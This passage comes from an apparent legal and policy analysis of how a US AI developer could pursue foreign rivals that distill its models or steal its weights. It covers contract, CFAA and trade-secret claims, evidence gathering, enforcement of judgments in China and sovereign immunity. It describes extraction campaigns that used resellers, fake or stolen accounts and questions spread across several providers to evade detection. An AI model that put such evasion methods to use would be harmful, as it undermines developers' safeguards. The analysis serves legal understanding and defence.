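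Larkfield's case could also be stronger if a former employee were involved. Tishler imagines an engineer who knows which questions best bring out a model's distinctive abilities and uses that knowledge to run distillation for a new employer. The questioning method may be a trade secret even if every question is allowed, and courts already know how to handle claims that an employee took a secret method.

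Tiwari wants Congress to fill the gap by extending "improper means" to cover large-scale extraction through an authorised account when the purpose is to replicate a competitor's model. Sokhansanj opposes such new rights, arguing that developers who trained on other people's work should not get broad powers to stop others from learning from theirs.

### Who agreed to the terms?

A model's owner can sue for breach of contract without proving that anything was secret. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models. If a competitor opened an account in its own name, accepted such terms and trained its model on the outputs, it breached the contract.

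Lying about its identity would not help the competitor. A party tricked into a contract can usually choose to cancel or enforce it, so Larkfield could hold the competitor to terms it was never eligible to accept.

Resellers make this harder, because the terms bind only the customer who accepts them. How much protection this gives the competitor depends on its relationship with the intermediary:

- The reseller opened the accounts on the competitor's instructions. Larkfield can argue that the reseller was the competitor's agent. Agency law generally binds a company to contracts that its agent makes for it, even if the other party did not know the company was involved.
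- The reseller sells access to thousands of customers from its own accounts. Larkfield's contract is then probably with the reseller alone. It could sue the competitor for inducing the reseller to break the terms, but it would have to prove that the competitor knew of them and intended the breach. A company that uses a reseller because Larkfield has banned it will struggle to plead ignorance.
- The competitor bought a file of answers from a broker. It may not have known whose model they came from, and Larkfield probably has no contract claim against it. ClawBeat lists buying users' transcripts from resellers among the methods that Anthropic reported in September.

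The competitor could also argue that copyright law overrides the contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells web data, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. Larkfield probably does not own its model's answers either. Larkfield would reply that it is enforcing a paying customer's promise about how to use a service, which is less like a copyright claim than a ban on copying public web pages is.

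Contract damages normally cover only the claimant's loss, whereas the DTSA also lets a claimant recover the defendant's gain. Lawyers quoted in the Hindustan Times suggest that American developers could claim for lost sales, since distillation may let rivals build competing models more cheaply. Suppose the competitor spent $5 million on answers and its new model took $40 million of business from Larkfield. To recover any of the $40 million, Larkfield would have to show which customers would have stayed if the competitor had trained without those answers.

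The competitor would credit its own engineers, and even people who want to punish distillers partly support this defence. Fedasiuk attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. He also thinks Moonshot's work on coordinating groups of AI agents was its own.

If the terms bind the competitor, they may also solve Larkfield's jurisdiction problem. US courts usually enforce a clause specifying where the parties must litigate, even in a standard-form contract. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the Supreme Court enforced one printed on a cruise ticket. Such a clause in online terms can therefore bind a customer who never negotiated it, if the customer had fair notice and agreed to the terms.

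A competitor that gets access through a reseller is harder to bind to these clauses. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, has applied them to outsiders whose conduct was closely related to the contract. Larkfield could cite those cases, but the competitor would object that it cannot consent to a court's jurisdiction through terms that only the reseller accepted. If Larkfield cannot prove the competitor's link to the reseller, it may lose both its contract claim and its easiest way to establish jurisdiction.

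### When does using an account become unauthorised access?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access, and it lets some victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he could lawfully use for his job. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Act, because the Act concerns which parts of a system someone may enter, not why they enter. By the same logic, an ordinary customer does not violate the CFAA by using Larkfield's answers for a forbidden purpose.

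Tiwari concludes that a distiller with a paid subscription and a valid key is not accessing anything without authorisation. That seems right for a customer who signed up honestly, but doubtful for one that Larkfield has already banned. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook had revoked permission by letter. Sokhansanj considers the CFAA a more promising basis for legal action than trade-secret law. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

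Larkfield's position therefore depends partly on whether it has told the competitor to stay away. Suppose Larkfield closes 300 accounts without knowing who is behind them, and the competitor opens 300 more. The competitor may argue that Larkfield closed the accounts for breaking usage rules and never barred the company itself. If Larkfield has already written to the competitor to bar it by name, the competitor will find it much harder to defend opening an account under a false name.

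A general ban on customers from China is a less certain basis for a claim. It restricts who may access the service, as *Van Buren* requires, but it may appear only in the terms of service, and courts are reluctant to treat every breach of those terms as a computer crime. A claim is easiest to make when login details were stolen. ClawBeat reports that some of the campaigns Anthropic described used illegally obtained keys and stolen credit cards.

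Larkfield may recover little money even for a clear violation. A civil claim usually rests on a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and the Court in *Van Buren* associated "loss" with technological harm, such as damage to a system and the cost of responding. Larkfield might recover what it spent on tracing the accounts, but probably not its lost sales. It could also ask for a court order barring the competitor from its servers, although it is already trying to keep the competitor out.

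### Who owns an answer?

A model's outputs may have no copyright owner. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. An output can have some protection if a person contributed enough to it, but that person is more likely to be whoever wrote the prompt. In a distillation case, the author would then be someone working for the competitor.

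Larkfield owns the copyright in code its programmers wrote, but a distiller does not copy that code. Sokhansanj rules out copyright for these reasons and considers patents a poor fit too. Fedasiuk also accepts that model outputs alone are not copyrightable.

AI developers might not want to win this argument. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use. Anthropic had told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training uses works to analyse statistical relationships between words and concepts, according to Computer Weekly. A company that had trained on Claude's answers could describe its use of those answers in the same way.

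### Proving who trained on what

For most of these claims, Larkfield has to prove that the competitor was responsible for the accounts. For some, it must also prove that the competitor trained a model on the answers. The developers have published much more about the accounts than about the training.

Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. This is good circumstantial evidence if it is accurate, but it comes from the accuser. Fedasiuk, writing before the security agencies' September advisory, noted that the evidence had so far come from the developers' own investigations. He wants an independent body to learn to verify such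 attacks before the government punishes anyone for them.

A developer may also see only part of a distillation campaign. Customers can reach Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises not to share their questions and answers with the companies that make the models. CNAS explains that when a distiller spreads its questions across several providers, each provider sees only a fragment. A lawsuit would help, because Larkfield could ask the court to order an American cloud company to produce its records.

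The competitor usually holds the evidence that it trained on a model's outputs. In the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Elon Musk admitted that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Tishler explains why validation could be an effective defence. A company that validates its model against Larkfield's sends large numbers of structured questions and saves the replies, as a company distilling the model would. Larkfield may be unable to tell the two activities apart, and only the competitor's records would show whether it used the answers for training or testing.

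Similarities between the models are not conclusive either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. But a model could pick up such traces from AI-written text that other people had posted online, or from another Chinese model whose developer had done the distilling. The competitor might therefore benefit from Larkfield's answers without ever querying Larkfield's model.

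Some companies and universities have themselves published evidence that they trained models on OpenAI's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and The Straits Times describes several of them. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material for training smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen family. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a larger Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. The two papers establish how the researchers used OpenAI's outputs. But the university's project was tiny compared with the campaigns that Anthropic describes, and neither paper shows who ran those campaigns.

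### Why no developer seems to have sued

As of early December 2026, no US developer appears to have sued a foreign company for distillation. In May, Tishler knew of no published decision directly on the question, even between American companies. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime's industry institute, accused Anthropic of using litigation to protect a monopoly. But Anthropic had made its distillation accusations in a blog post and a letter to senators, not in court.

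The nearest case is Microsoft's December 2024 suit against the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. People used this access to make nonconsensual deepfake images. CNAS reports that the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Microsoft could point to stolen credentials and did not need to prove that anyone had trained a model.

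The lawyers quoted in the Hindustan Times say that evidence is difficult to gather and that a long court battle offers little benefit in such a fast-moving industry. If Larkfield won after three years, the model that the competitor had distilled would probably be obsolete. Fedasiuk doubts there is any court in which Moonshot would pay. A developer may also worry about what it would have to disclose, since the defendant would ask how the developer detects distillation and whether it has ever trained on a rival's outputs itself. Musk's testimony suggests that the second question could be embarrassing.

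Technical defences also work faster than a lawsuit, which would barely have begun a month after filing. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened theirs in September, and by October Anthropic reported that illicit extraction from Claude had fallen by 90 to 99%, according to CafeF. Chinese researchers told the technology site 36Kr that data they once got in a single attempt could now take ten.

### How much capability passes this way?

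Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. This works out at about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. If every company's exchanges were that long, the totals would be roughly these:

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic reported | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 120–325 billion |
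| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 270–720 billion |

For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for a stage of R1's training in which the model learned to imitate good solutions. CNAS writes that the extracted tokens, even divided among the three companies in the February report, would exceed that figure "by orders of magnitude". This claim is too strong, because an equal third would be 8 to 21 times as large, and the real shares were far from equal. DeepSeek's share works out to less than the R1 dataset, although Anthropic could count only the exchanges it had detected, and DeepSeek may have taken more from other developers.

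The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much a model improved. CNAS reports that Epoch AI made limited measurements of publicly available distilled models and found that distillation meaningfully improved their scores on specific benchmarks. But a large developer has its own data, engineers and other ways to improve a model, and these measurements do not show how much distillation adds to them.

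According to CNAS, to measure how much distilled data improves a Chinese model, researchers would have to train the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the data and once without. They have neither the original model nor its private training data, and the distilled data is scattered among American providers. Even if they had the model and all the data, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today, and Epoch AI projects more than $1 billion by 2027. The result might soon be out of date, because developers now use American models to grade their own models' work as well as to supply answers. The value of that grading probably differs a great deal between a short problem and one that takes millions of tokens to solve.

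Comparing finished models does not show whether distillation produced their abilities. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of practical programming than on abstract puzzles. This could be because programming skill is easier to extract through distillation, or because Chinese companies chose to focus limited resources on skills that customers pay for.

CNAS infers that distillation is worthwhile because skilled firms in a competitive market would otherwise be making a serious mistake by running these campaigns. That is a fair inference, but it shows only that the answers are worth more than they cost. If they cost little, the benefit may be small. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models, yet had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's February report. This suggests that strong models may not require heavy distillation,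 but OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo of harvesting outputs from a different teacher model.

People's estimates of distillation's overall effect tend to follow their interests. An Anthropic executive said in July that distillation had helped China cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 6–9 months. The US security agencies called it "the critical core" of China's AI development. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. But Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, one of the alleged victims, also doubts that distillation is the main reason for China's recent advances.

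DeepSeek's own researchers may offer a more informative estimate. They reportedly told colleagues that the American lead, which they put at three to six months, could grow to about nine if distillation became impossible, according to CafeF, which cites The Information. On that estimate, distillation shortens the lead by roughly three to six months. The fall in extraction since September should provide a rough test, because if distillation mattered that much, the lead should widen over the next year. But BIS tightened the rules on renting chips abroad in November, so it will be difficult to tell which change caused any widening.

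## Can a US judgment be enforced in an adversary state?

Suppose Larkfield's $200 million judgment against the Chinese competitor consists of $80 million in compensation and $120 million in punitive damages. Apart from the $5 million in New York, the competitor's assets are all in China, where no treaty obliges a court to honour an American judgment. Larkfield can still ask a Chinese court to recognise the judgment, or find something outside China that the competitor cannot do without. A mistake in the first weeks of the lawsuit may rule out recognition in China.

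### Delivering the complaint

The United States and China both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court papers abroad. China objects to service by post, so Larkfield has to send a translated complaint to the Ministry of Justice in Beijing, which forwards it for local delivery. This can take many months, and the Convention lets China refuse if it thinks delivery would infringe its sovereignty or security.

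American courts allow some quicker methods of service. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Convention does not apply if the plaintiff can validly serve a foreign company through its US subsidiary. Some judges have let plaintiffs serve Chinese companies by email, while others think the Convention forbids it. If Larkfield uses the official channel, makes reasonable efforts to confirm delivery and hears nothing for six months, the court may enter a default judgment.

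The quicker methods are risky if Larkfield hopes to collect in China. Chinese courts refuse to recognise a judgment if the defendant was not properly summoned, and they are unlikely to accept a summons emailed without going through the Chinese government. Larkfield could end up with a judgment it can enforce only against the $5 million in New York.

### Evidence in China

The competitor's own servers hold the records that would show how it used the weights. In an American lawsuit, each side normally has to hand over relevant documents, but Chinese law does not let foreign lawyers gather evidence in China without permission. Larkfield's lawyers may not question an engineer in Shanghai under oath, even by video, so a willing witness usually has to travel, often to Hong Kong. Larkfield could request documents through a second treaty, the Hague Evidence Convention. But China accepts such requests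 only for clearly identified documents closely connected to the case, and Larkfield does not know what training logs the competitor keeps.

Even a competitor willing to cooperate could not simply send the files, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in the country to give data stored there to a foreign court without official approval. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, advises companies in foreign disputes over intellectual property (IP) to serve documents and gather evidence through bodies such as the Ministry of Justice, the courts and the foreign ministry.

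In 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued Decree 801, a regulation on foreign-related IP disputes. It took effect on 1 May and restricts providing evidence outside mainland China (Mok 2025, *State Council, Provisions for Handling Foreign-Related Intellectual Property Disputes*). For that restriction, it mostly refers companies to existing laws on data, state secrets and technology exports.

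The decree's provisions on retaliation are more novel. The draft of July 2024 had 12 articles, and the final version has 18 (Pick, *Intellectual Property as a National Security Measure*, 2025). The new Articles 15 to 17 target those who "use intellectual property disputes as an excuse to contain and suppress China" (National Law Review, *Regulations of the State Council on the Settlement of Foreign-Related Intellectual Property*, 2025). Under Article 17, a Chinese company can sue anyone who carries out a foreign state's discriminatory restrictions against it on such a pretext.

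The official account, Xinhua's *China issues regulations on resolving foreign-related IP disputes* (2025), emphasises training and early warnings for companies. China IPR's *Navigating the New Chinese Regulations on Foreign IP Disputes* (2025) notes that the decree binds courts as well as government agencies, and that one consultancy sees it as preparation for "IP lawfare". A damages award between two companies does not look much like a foreign state's restriction, but an American order for distributors to stop selling a Chinese product looks more like one, and a distributor in Shenzhen might worry about obeying it.

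An American judge can still demand the documents. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a US court can order a party to produce evidence from abroad without going through the Hague Evidence Convention, and that a foreign law against producing it does not automatically excuse a refusal. If the party refuses, the judge can fine it or tell the jury to assume that the documents would have hurt its case. These penalties matter much less to a competitor that never appears in the California court than to a defendant that is trying to win.

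### How a Chinese court would decide

Chinese courts recognise a foreign judgment under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity. China Justice Observer's *December 2025 Update* (2025), a list of recognition cases, counts 35 Chinese treaties that cover judgments. None of them is with the United States, so Larkfield would have to rely on reciprocity.

For years, reciprocity generally meant that a Chinese court would enforce a country's judgments only if that country's courts had already enforced a Chinese one. An American court enforced a Chinese judgment in 2009. A Chinese court relied on that precedent in 2017 to enforce a US money judgment for the first time, according to *Convergence and the Circulation of Money Judgments* (Simowitz, 2019). But Law.asia reports that a court in Nanchang later refused to enforce a US judgment despite the same precedent and did not explain why.

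The Supreme People's Court loosened the reciprocity test in a policy document at the end of 2021. According to China Justice Observer's *August 2022 Update* (2022), one of the new tests is *de jure* reciprocity, which requires only that the foreign country's law would allow its courts to recognise a Chinese judgment. American state laws generally allow this, so reciprocity is now a smaller obstacle than it was in 2017.

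A Chinese court could still refuse to enforce Larkfield's judgment on several grounds. It can refuse if the American court had no proper connection with the dispute. A case about an engineer who copied files in California should pass that test easily, but one that depends on a foreign company's visit to an American trade show might not. The court can also refuse if a Chinese court has already decided the same dispute, which gives the competitor a reason to sue first in China.

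The public-policy exception covers judgments that violate the basic principles of Chinese law or harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest, according to the US-China Business Council's *Trending Toward Reciprocity*. An ordinary commercial debt rarely raises these concerns, but a judgment could if it would bankrupt a leading Chinese AI developer or reveal what the developer supplies to the interior ministry.

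*Punitive damages.* The 2021 policy lets a court refuse the part of an award that greatly exceeds the claimant's actual loss. A Guangzhou court took this approach to a series of American fraud judgments, enforcing the compensatory damages but not the punitive ones. Two-thirds of the damages Motorola won for trade-secret theft were punitive. If a court treated Larkfield's $200 million award the same way, Larkfield could hope for at most $80 million. It might recover less if the $80 million represents research costs the competitor saved, because those savings are the competitor's gain rather than Larkfield's loss.

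*Intellectual property.* The 2021 policy also excludes IP and unfair-competition cases, because these rights are closely tied to the country that grants them. Chinese law treats trade-secret theft as both, so Larkfield could not be sure of getting the looser reciprocity test. A Beijing court has nonetheless enforced a South Korean trademark judgment, which Conflict of Laws' *August 2023 Update* (2023) calls the first foreign IP judgment enforced by a Chinese court. No American IP judgment had therefore succeeded by then.

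*Injunctions.* A preliminary injunction is not a final judgment, so a Chinese court will not enforce it. A permanent order to stop using the weights would be final, but enforcing it would require a Chinese court to supervise a Chinese company's computers on the basis of American trade-secret law, so Larkfield should not count on enforcement.

### The record of US judgments in China

Chinese courts seem to have recognised US judgments in six of 13 listed cases and refused in five, with the other two ending in some other way. In 2020, Conflict of Laws listed seven cases, with two recognised and three refused. A later edition from China Justice Observer listed 12, with six recognised and four refused. The December 2025 edition added one case involving the United States and highlighted a refusal, *Sunvalley Solar v. Baoding Tianwei Solarfilms*.

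This is much better than outright rejection, but 13 cases are too few for a useful estimate of Larkfield's odds. Some of the six successes came from the one series in Guangzhou. The lists also include only cases that someone thought worth filing and that the compilers could find.

Recognition of a judgment does not guarantee payment. Conflict of Laws' *How many monetary judgments that Chinese courts decided to enforce* gives the example of Kolmar, which won recognition of a foreign judgment in China in a landmark case, but the decision does not show that Kolmar ever recovered its money.

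Larkfield's chances would be worse in Russia. Russia stopped cooperating with the United States on serving court papers in civil cases in 2003, so the official channel does not work. It has no treaty with the United States on judgments, and a 2020 law gives its own courts exclusive jurisdiction over many disputes involving Russian companies under foreign sanctions. Such a company can also ask a Russian court to forbid its opponent from suing abroad and to impose a heavy financial penalty if the opponent disobeys.

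### Arbitration

Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties agree to accept. Under the New York Convention of 1958, which binds China, the United States and about 170 other countries, courts must enforce foreign arbitral awards unless one of a few exceptions applies. A court cannot refuse just because it thinks the arbitrators decided wrongly. A Chinese court that wants to refuse a foreign award must first get approval from higher courts, up to the Supreme People's Court. Larkfield would therefore rather ask a Shanghai court to enforce an arbitral award than a California judgment.

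The main difficulty is that arbitration requires an agreement. Larkfield could put an arbitration clause in its contracts with engineers, customers and joint-venture partners, but a competitor that receives the weights from a departing employee has no contract with Larkfield. A competitor that uses a reseller will deny being bound by the reseller's contract, just as it would in court.

An arbitration clause can also prevent enforcement. In *Sunvalley*, the American claimant sued in a US court despite a valid arbitration agreement and won by default. A Chinese court refused to enforce the judgment, holding that the defendant had not given up its right to arbitrate by failing to appear in the US case, according to China Justice Observer.

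Arbitrators also lack a court's power to punish disobedience. Arbitration may therefore suit Larkfield if the competitor's assets are in China, and a US court may suit it better if the competitor does business elsewhere. Arbitration is again less promising if the assets are in Russia. Russia belongs to the New York Convention, but in 2024 its Supreme Court refused to enforce a foreign award partly because the arbitrators came from countries that Russia calls unfriendly.

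### Suing in a Chinese court

Larkfield could avoid the recognition problem by suing in China under Chinese law. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law protects trade secrets, and since 2019 it has shifted part of the burden of proof to the defendant once the owner produces initial evidence of theft. A court can order a thief to stop using the secret and award punitive damages of up to five times the basic amount. If the court can't establish either the owner's loss or the thief's gain, it can award at most 5 million yuan, or about $700,000.

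The best-known recent case resembles the departing-employee route. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court ordered the electric-car maker WM Motor to pay its rival Geely about 640 million yuan ($88 million), then a Chinese record, after nearly 40 Geely employees had moved to WM with Geely's technical secrets. The award was about a fifth of the $407.4 million that Motorola won under the DTSA, and Geely may collect little of its award because WM was already in insolvency proceedings.

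But Geely is a Chinese company, so its success is weak evidence of an American developer's chances against a company that China considers strategically important. Managing IP's *China's IP courts*, a sponsored article, reports that the Supreme People's Court's IP tribunal concluded 475 cases involving foreign parties in 2025, and that the number of such cases has grown by an average of 18.7% a year. These figures suggest that foreign companies increasingly use Chinese courts, but they do not show how often those companies win or separate trade secret cases from patent cases.

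A Chinese case also has no American-style exchange of documents, so Larkfield would need most of its evidence before it sued. It would then have to explain its secret to a court in the country it wanted to keep the secret from. The judges could restrict who sees the material, but Larkfield might reasonably decide that an uncertain award was not worth the risk.

### How Motorola has collected from Hytera

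Motorola has collected a large sum from Hytera, a Chinese company, by relying on an American court's power over the company itself. After the jury's verdict in 2020, Hytera's two American subsidiaries went into bankruptcy. Motorola asked for a permanent worldwide ban on the radios that used its secrets. Judge Charles Norgle refused, partly because a ban could cause difficulties during the pandemic. He instead ordered Hytera to pay royalties of $80.32 for each radio and $378.16 for each repeater sold from July 2019 onwards.

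Hytera failed to put about $49 million into escrow, to be held during the appeals, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023). Judge Martha Pacold, who had taken over the case, held Hytera in contempt in August 2023. She thought fines would be ineffective and proposed halting its sales of two-way radios worldwide, as Urgent Communications' *Judge rules Hytera parent in contempt, proposes to halt two-way-radio sales globally* reports. Hytera then paid the money into escrow, and she dropped the proposed ban, according to Critical Comms' *Motorola v Hytera*.

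By then Hytera had also sued in China over its H-Series, radios it had launched in October 2021 and said it had redesigned without Motorola's secrets. In June 2022 it asked a court in Shenzhen, its home city, to declare that these radios did not infringe Motorola's rights. Hytera told neither Motorola nor Judge Norgle, who was still settling the royalty order, and Motorola learned of the case only when the Shenzhen court served it in November 2023. After a hearing in January 2024, the court rejected Motorola's objections to its jurisdiction and to how it had served the papers. It asked Motorola to submit evidence by 1 April, including Motorola's source code and trade secrets.

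On 25 March, Judge Pacold granted Motorola an anti-suit injunction, which forbids a party to continue a lawsuit in another court. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), she called the Shenzhen case a mirror image of the American one, which had already filled more than 92,750 pages and reached final judgment on the older radios. Because such an order in effect restricts a foreign court, she had to weigh respect for that court against the burden of duplicate litigation. Hytera reasonably objected that no American jury had considered the H-Series, which Judge Norgle had left out of the royalty order for that reason. But Hytera had weakened its position by not mentioning the Shenzhen case while the parties argued over that order.

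Hytera continued to take part in the Shenzhen case, and on 2 April Judge Pacold held it in contempt again. The court's *Order for Contempt Sanctions* (2024) barred Hytera, its affiliates and its resellers from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world, including analogue and cellular models that Motorola's lawsuit did not cover. It fined Hytera $1 million a day. Hytera also had to tell its customers about the ban and announce it on every regional version of its website.

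The Seventh Circuit refused to suspend these sanctions on 6 April. The next day, the Shenzhen judges agreed orally to let Hytera withdraw its case, according to Critical Comms' *Sanctions on Hytera halted by appeals court*. Urgent Communications' *Hytera global sales of two-way-radio products still blocked* reports that Judge Pacold kept the sanctions in place because she wanted written assurance from Shenzhen. Bott (2024) reports in *Hytera Says It'll Be A 'Shell' If 7th Circ. Doesn't End Sanctions* that Hytera told the appeals court it would become "an empty corporate shell".

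On 16 April the Seventh Circuit suspended the two-week-old sales ban, the duty to give notice and any further daily fines. It no longer saw a "realistic possibility" that these measures would achieve their purpose, according to The Critical Communications Review's *Hytera Resumes Global Business Activities* (2024). Hytera had already asked to withdraw its Shenzhen case, so more pressure on it could not make the court there act sooner. Motorola argued that only the sanctions had made Hytera seek dismissal in Shenzhen, according to Urgent Communications' *Hytera asks appeals court to halt injunction blocking sales of two-way-radio products*, and the timing supports this.

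Judge Pacold later held a week-long hearing on the H-Series. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), she found the new radios substantially the same as the old ones and ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest. It was the third time since 2023 that she had held Hytera in contempt, according to Motorola Solutions' *Hytera continues to use stolen trade secrets*.

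### What Hytera has paid and still owes

Motorola Solutions' *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, gives the position on 4 July 2026. In millions of dollars:

| Debt | Amount | What Motorola had received |
|---|---|---|
| Main judgment | 407.4 in trade-secret damages, plus copyright damages, interest, costs and legal fees | 232 |
| Royalties on the older radios | Depends on sales since July 2019 | 61 |
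| Royalties on the H-Series | About 116, under appeal | No payment reported |

If all of the $232 million counts towards the trade-secret damages, about $175 million of them remains. The original judgment also included $87.9 million in interest, costs and legal fees. The trial court has yet to recalculate the copyright damages, for which Motorola has requested at least $14.6 million, according to Law360's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. et al v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd. et al*.

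The Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera* (2026) puts the recovery at nearly half of the original $631.6 million award, but that figure includes the $61 million in royalties, which were not part of the award. Without the royalties, Motorola had recovered about 37% of the original award more than nine years after it sued.

A criminal case helped Motorola collect some of the recent payments from Hytera. Hytera pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to steal Motorola's secrets, and its March 2026 sentence requires it to pay Motorola $100 million a year until it has paid off the civil judgment. It paid $60 million in the first half of 2026. At the required rate, it would finish in 2028 or 2029.

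Appeals could change these amounts. Wood (2026) reports in *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign* that a Seventh Circuit panel seemed unsure in July 2026 whether Motorola was entitled to royalties on the H-Series under the 2022 order. The court had apparently not ruled by early December. Motorola also wants to add Hytera's latest radio to the lawsuit, according to Wood (2026) in *Motorola Rival Blasts 'Rush' To Add Latest Radio To IP Fight*.

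### A competitor with nothing abroad

Hytera had strong reasons to obey. It sold radios around the world, so a worldwide ban threatened far more than its US assets. Many of its distributors and customers were in countries where a US court order would worry them, even if local courts might not enforce it. Hytera had also appeared in the Illinois case and was still appealing, so it could not easily claim that the court lacked jurisdiction over it.

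A Chinese AI developer with a large foreign business would be vulnerable in the same way. Suppose Larkfield's competitor earns $300 million a year from customers in Europe and South-East Asia. Larkfield could take its judgment to courts in those countries, many of which enforce foreign money judgments more readily than China does, although some refuse to enforce punitive damages. It could also ask the California court to threaten the competitor's sales. The competitor might well decide it would rather pay $200 million than lose those markets.

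If the competitor earned only $3 million a year abroad, it would probably give up those customers and keep the weights. An AI developer's models can also be widely used abroad without earning it much. If it releases them openly, foreign companies can run them on their own computers without paying it, so Larkfield would have no payments to seize. A company that supplies only its own government has even less to lose. Larkfield could take the $5 million in New York, unless the competitor moved it first, but collecting the rest of the judgment would depend on a Chinese court.

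If the California court never had personal jurisdiction, the competitor can also ignore a worldwide sales ban and challenge the judgment wherever Larkfield tries to enforce it.

### When a government steals the weights

In the remote-theft route, a foreign intelligence service copies Larkfield's weights from abroad. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) protects foreign states and their agencies from suit in US courts unless an exception applies. Larkfield would probably try two exceptions.

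The commercial-activity exception covers some claims based on a state's business dealings, including acts abroad that have a direct effect in the United States. Under the FSIA, whether an act is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state's act is commercial if it is the type of act by which private parties trade, such as issuing bonds. Larkfield would argue that the service stole a valuable product and gave it to a commercial competitor, but breaking into a network is not a way of trading, even if the thief hopes to profit.

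The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning in *Broidy Capital Management v. Qatar* (2020). An American businessman accused Qatar of arranging to hack his computers and leak his emails, and his claims included theft of trade secrets. The court held that secret surveillance and espionage were not commercial activity, so Qatar was immune. Larkfield could point out that Qatar's alleged aim was to embarrass a political opponent, whereas Larkfield's thief wanted a product, but the FSIA requires courts to ignore purpose when deciding whether an activity is commercial.

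The tort exception covers injury, death, and damage to or loss of property in the United States. Several courts have held that the entire tort must take place there. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware and recording his activity. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Ethiopia was immune because the planning and sending had taken place abroad. By the same reasoning, the exception would not cover a service whose officers copy Larkfield's weights from an office in Beijing. Larkfield would also have to show that the copying counted as damage to or loss of property, since it would still have the file.

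If an officer entered Larkfield's building and copied the weights onto a drive, the whole tort might have taken place in California. But the exception excludes decisions that involve a state's policy discretion, and the court in *Broidy* thought this exclusion covered Qatar's alleged espionage. A private contractor is less protected. In *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that an Israeli spyware company could not claim immunity merely because its customers were governments. If a Chinese security firm carried out the theft, Larkfield could sue the firm but would have to find the firm's assets outside China.

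Larkfield has a better chance if a state-owned company later sells American customers a service built on the stolen weights, because selling software is commercial activity. But the Supreme Court held in *OBB Personenverkehr v. Sachs* (2015) that courts must look at the conduct at the core of a claim, so the company would argue that Larkfield's claim is really about the hacking. Larkfield would need to base its claim on the company's own use of the secret.

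Even a successful claim against a state may produce no money. In 2025 a federal court in Missouri entered a default judgment of more than $24 billion against China for hoarding protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. China took no part in the case and rejected the judgment. The FSIA protects much of a state's property from seizure, including embassies and most central-bank funds. To collect from the state itself under the commercial-activity exception, a claimant generally has to find property in the United States that the state used for the commercial activity behind the claim. An intelligence service that works from abroad is unlikely to have such property.

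## What can prosecutors, trade agencies and sanctions add to private claims?

Larkfield probably can't sue a foreign intelligence service for hacking it, and it may never collect a judgment from a competitor that keeps its assets in China. But the US government can also act on the same theft. Prosecutors can charge the thief, the US International Trade Commission (ITC) can block imports that depend on a stolen secret, and the State Department and Treasury can cut foreign companies off from American banks. These measures fall between private rights and export controls, because the government uses its own powers to respond to a wrong done to a private company.

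| Law | What triggers it | Who decides, and on what proof | What it can do to a company abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Espionage Act, section 1832 | Stealing a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, knowing or intending that this will injure the owner | A jury, beyond reasonable doubt | Fine it, if it appears in court |
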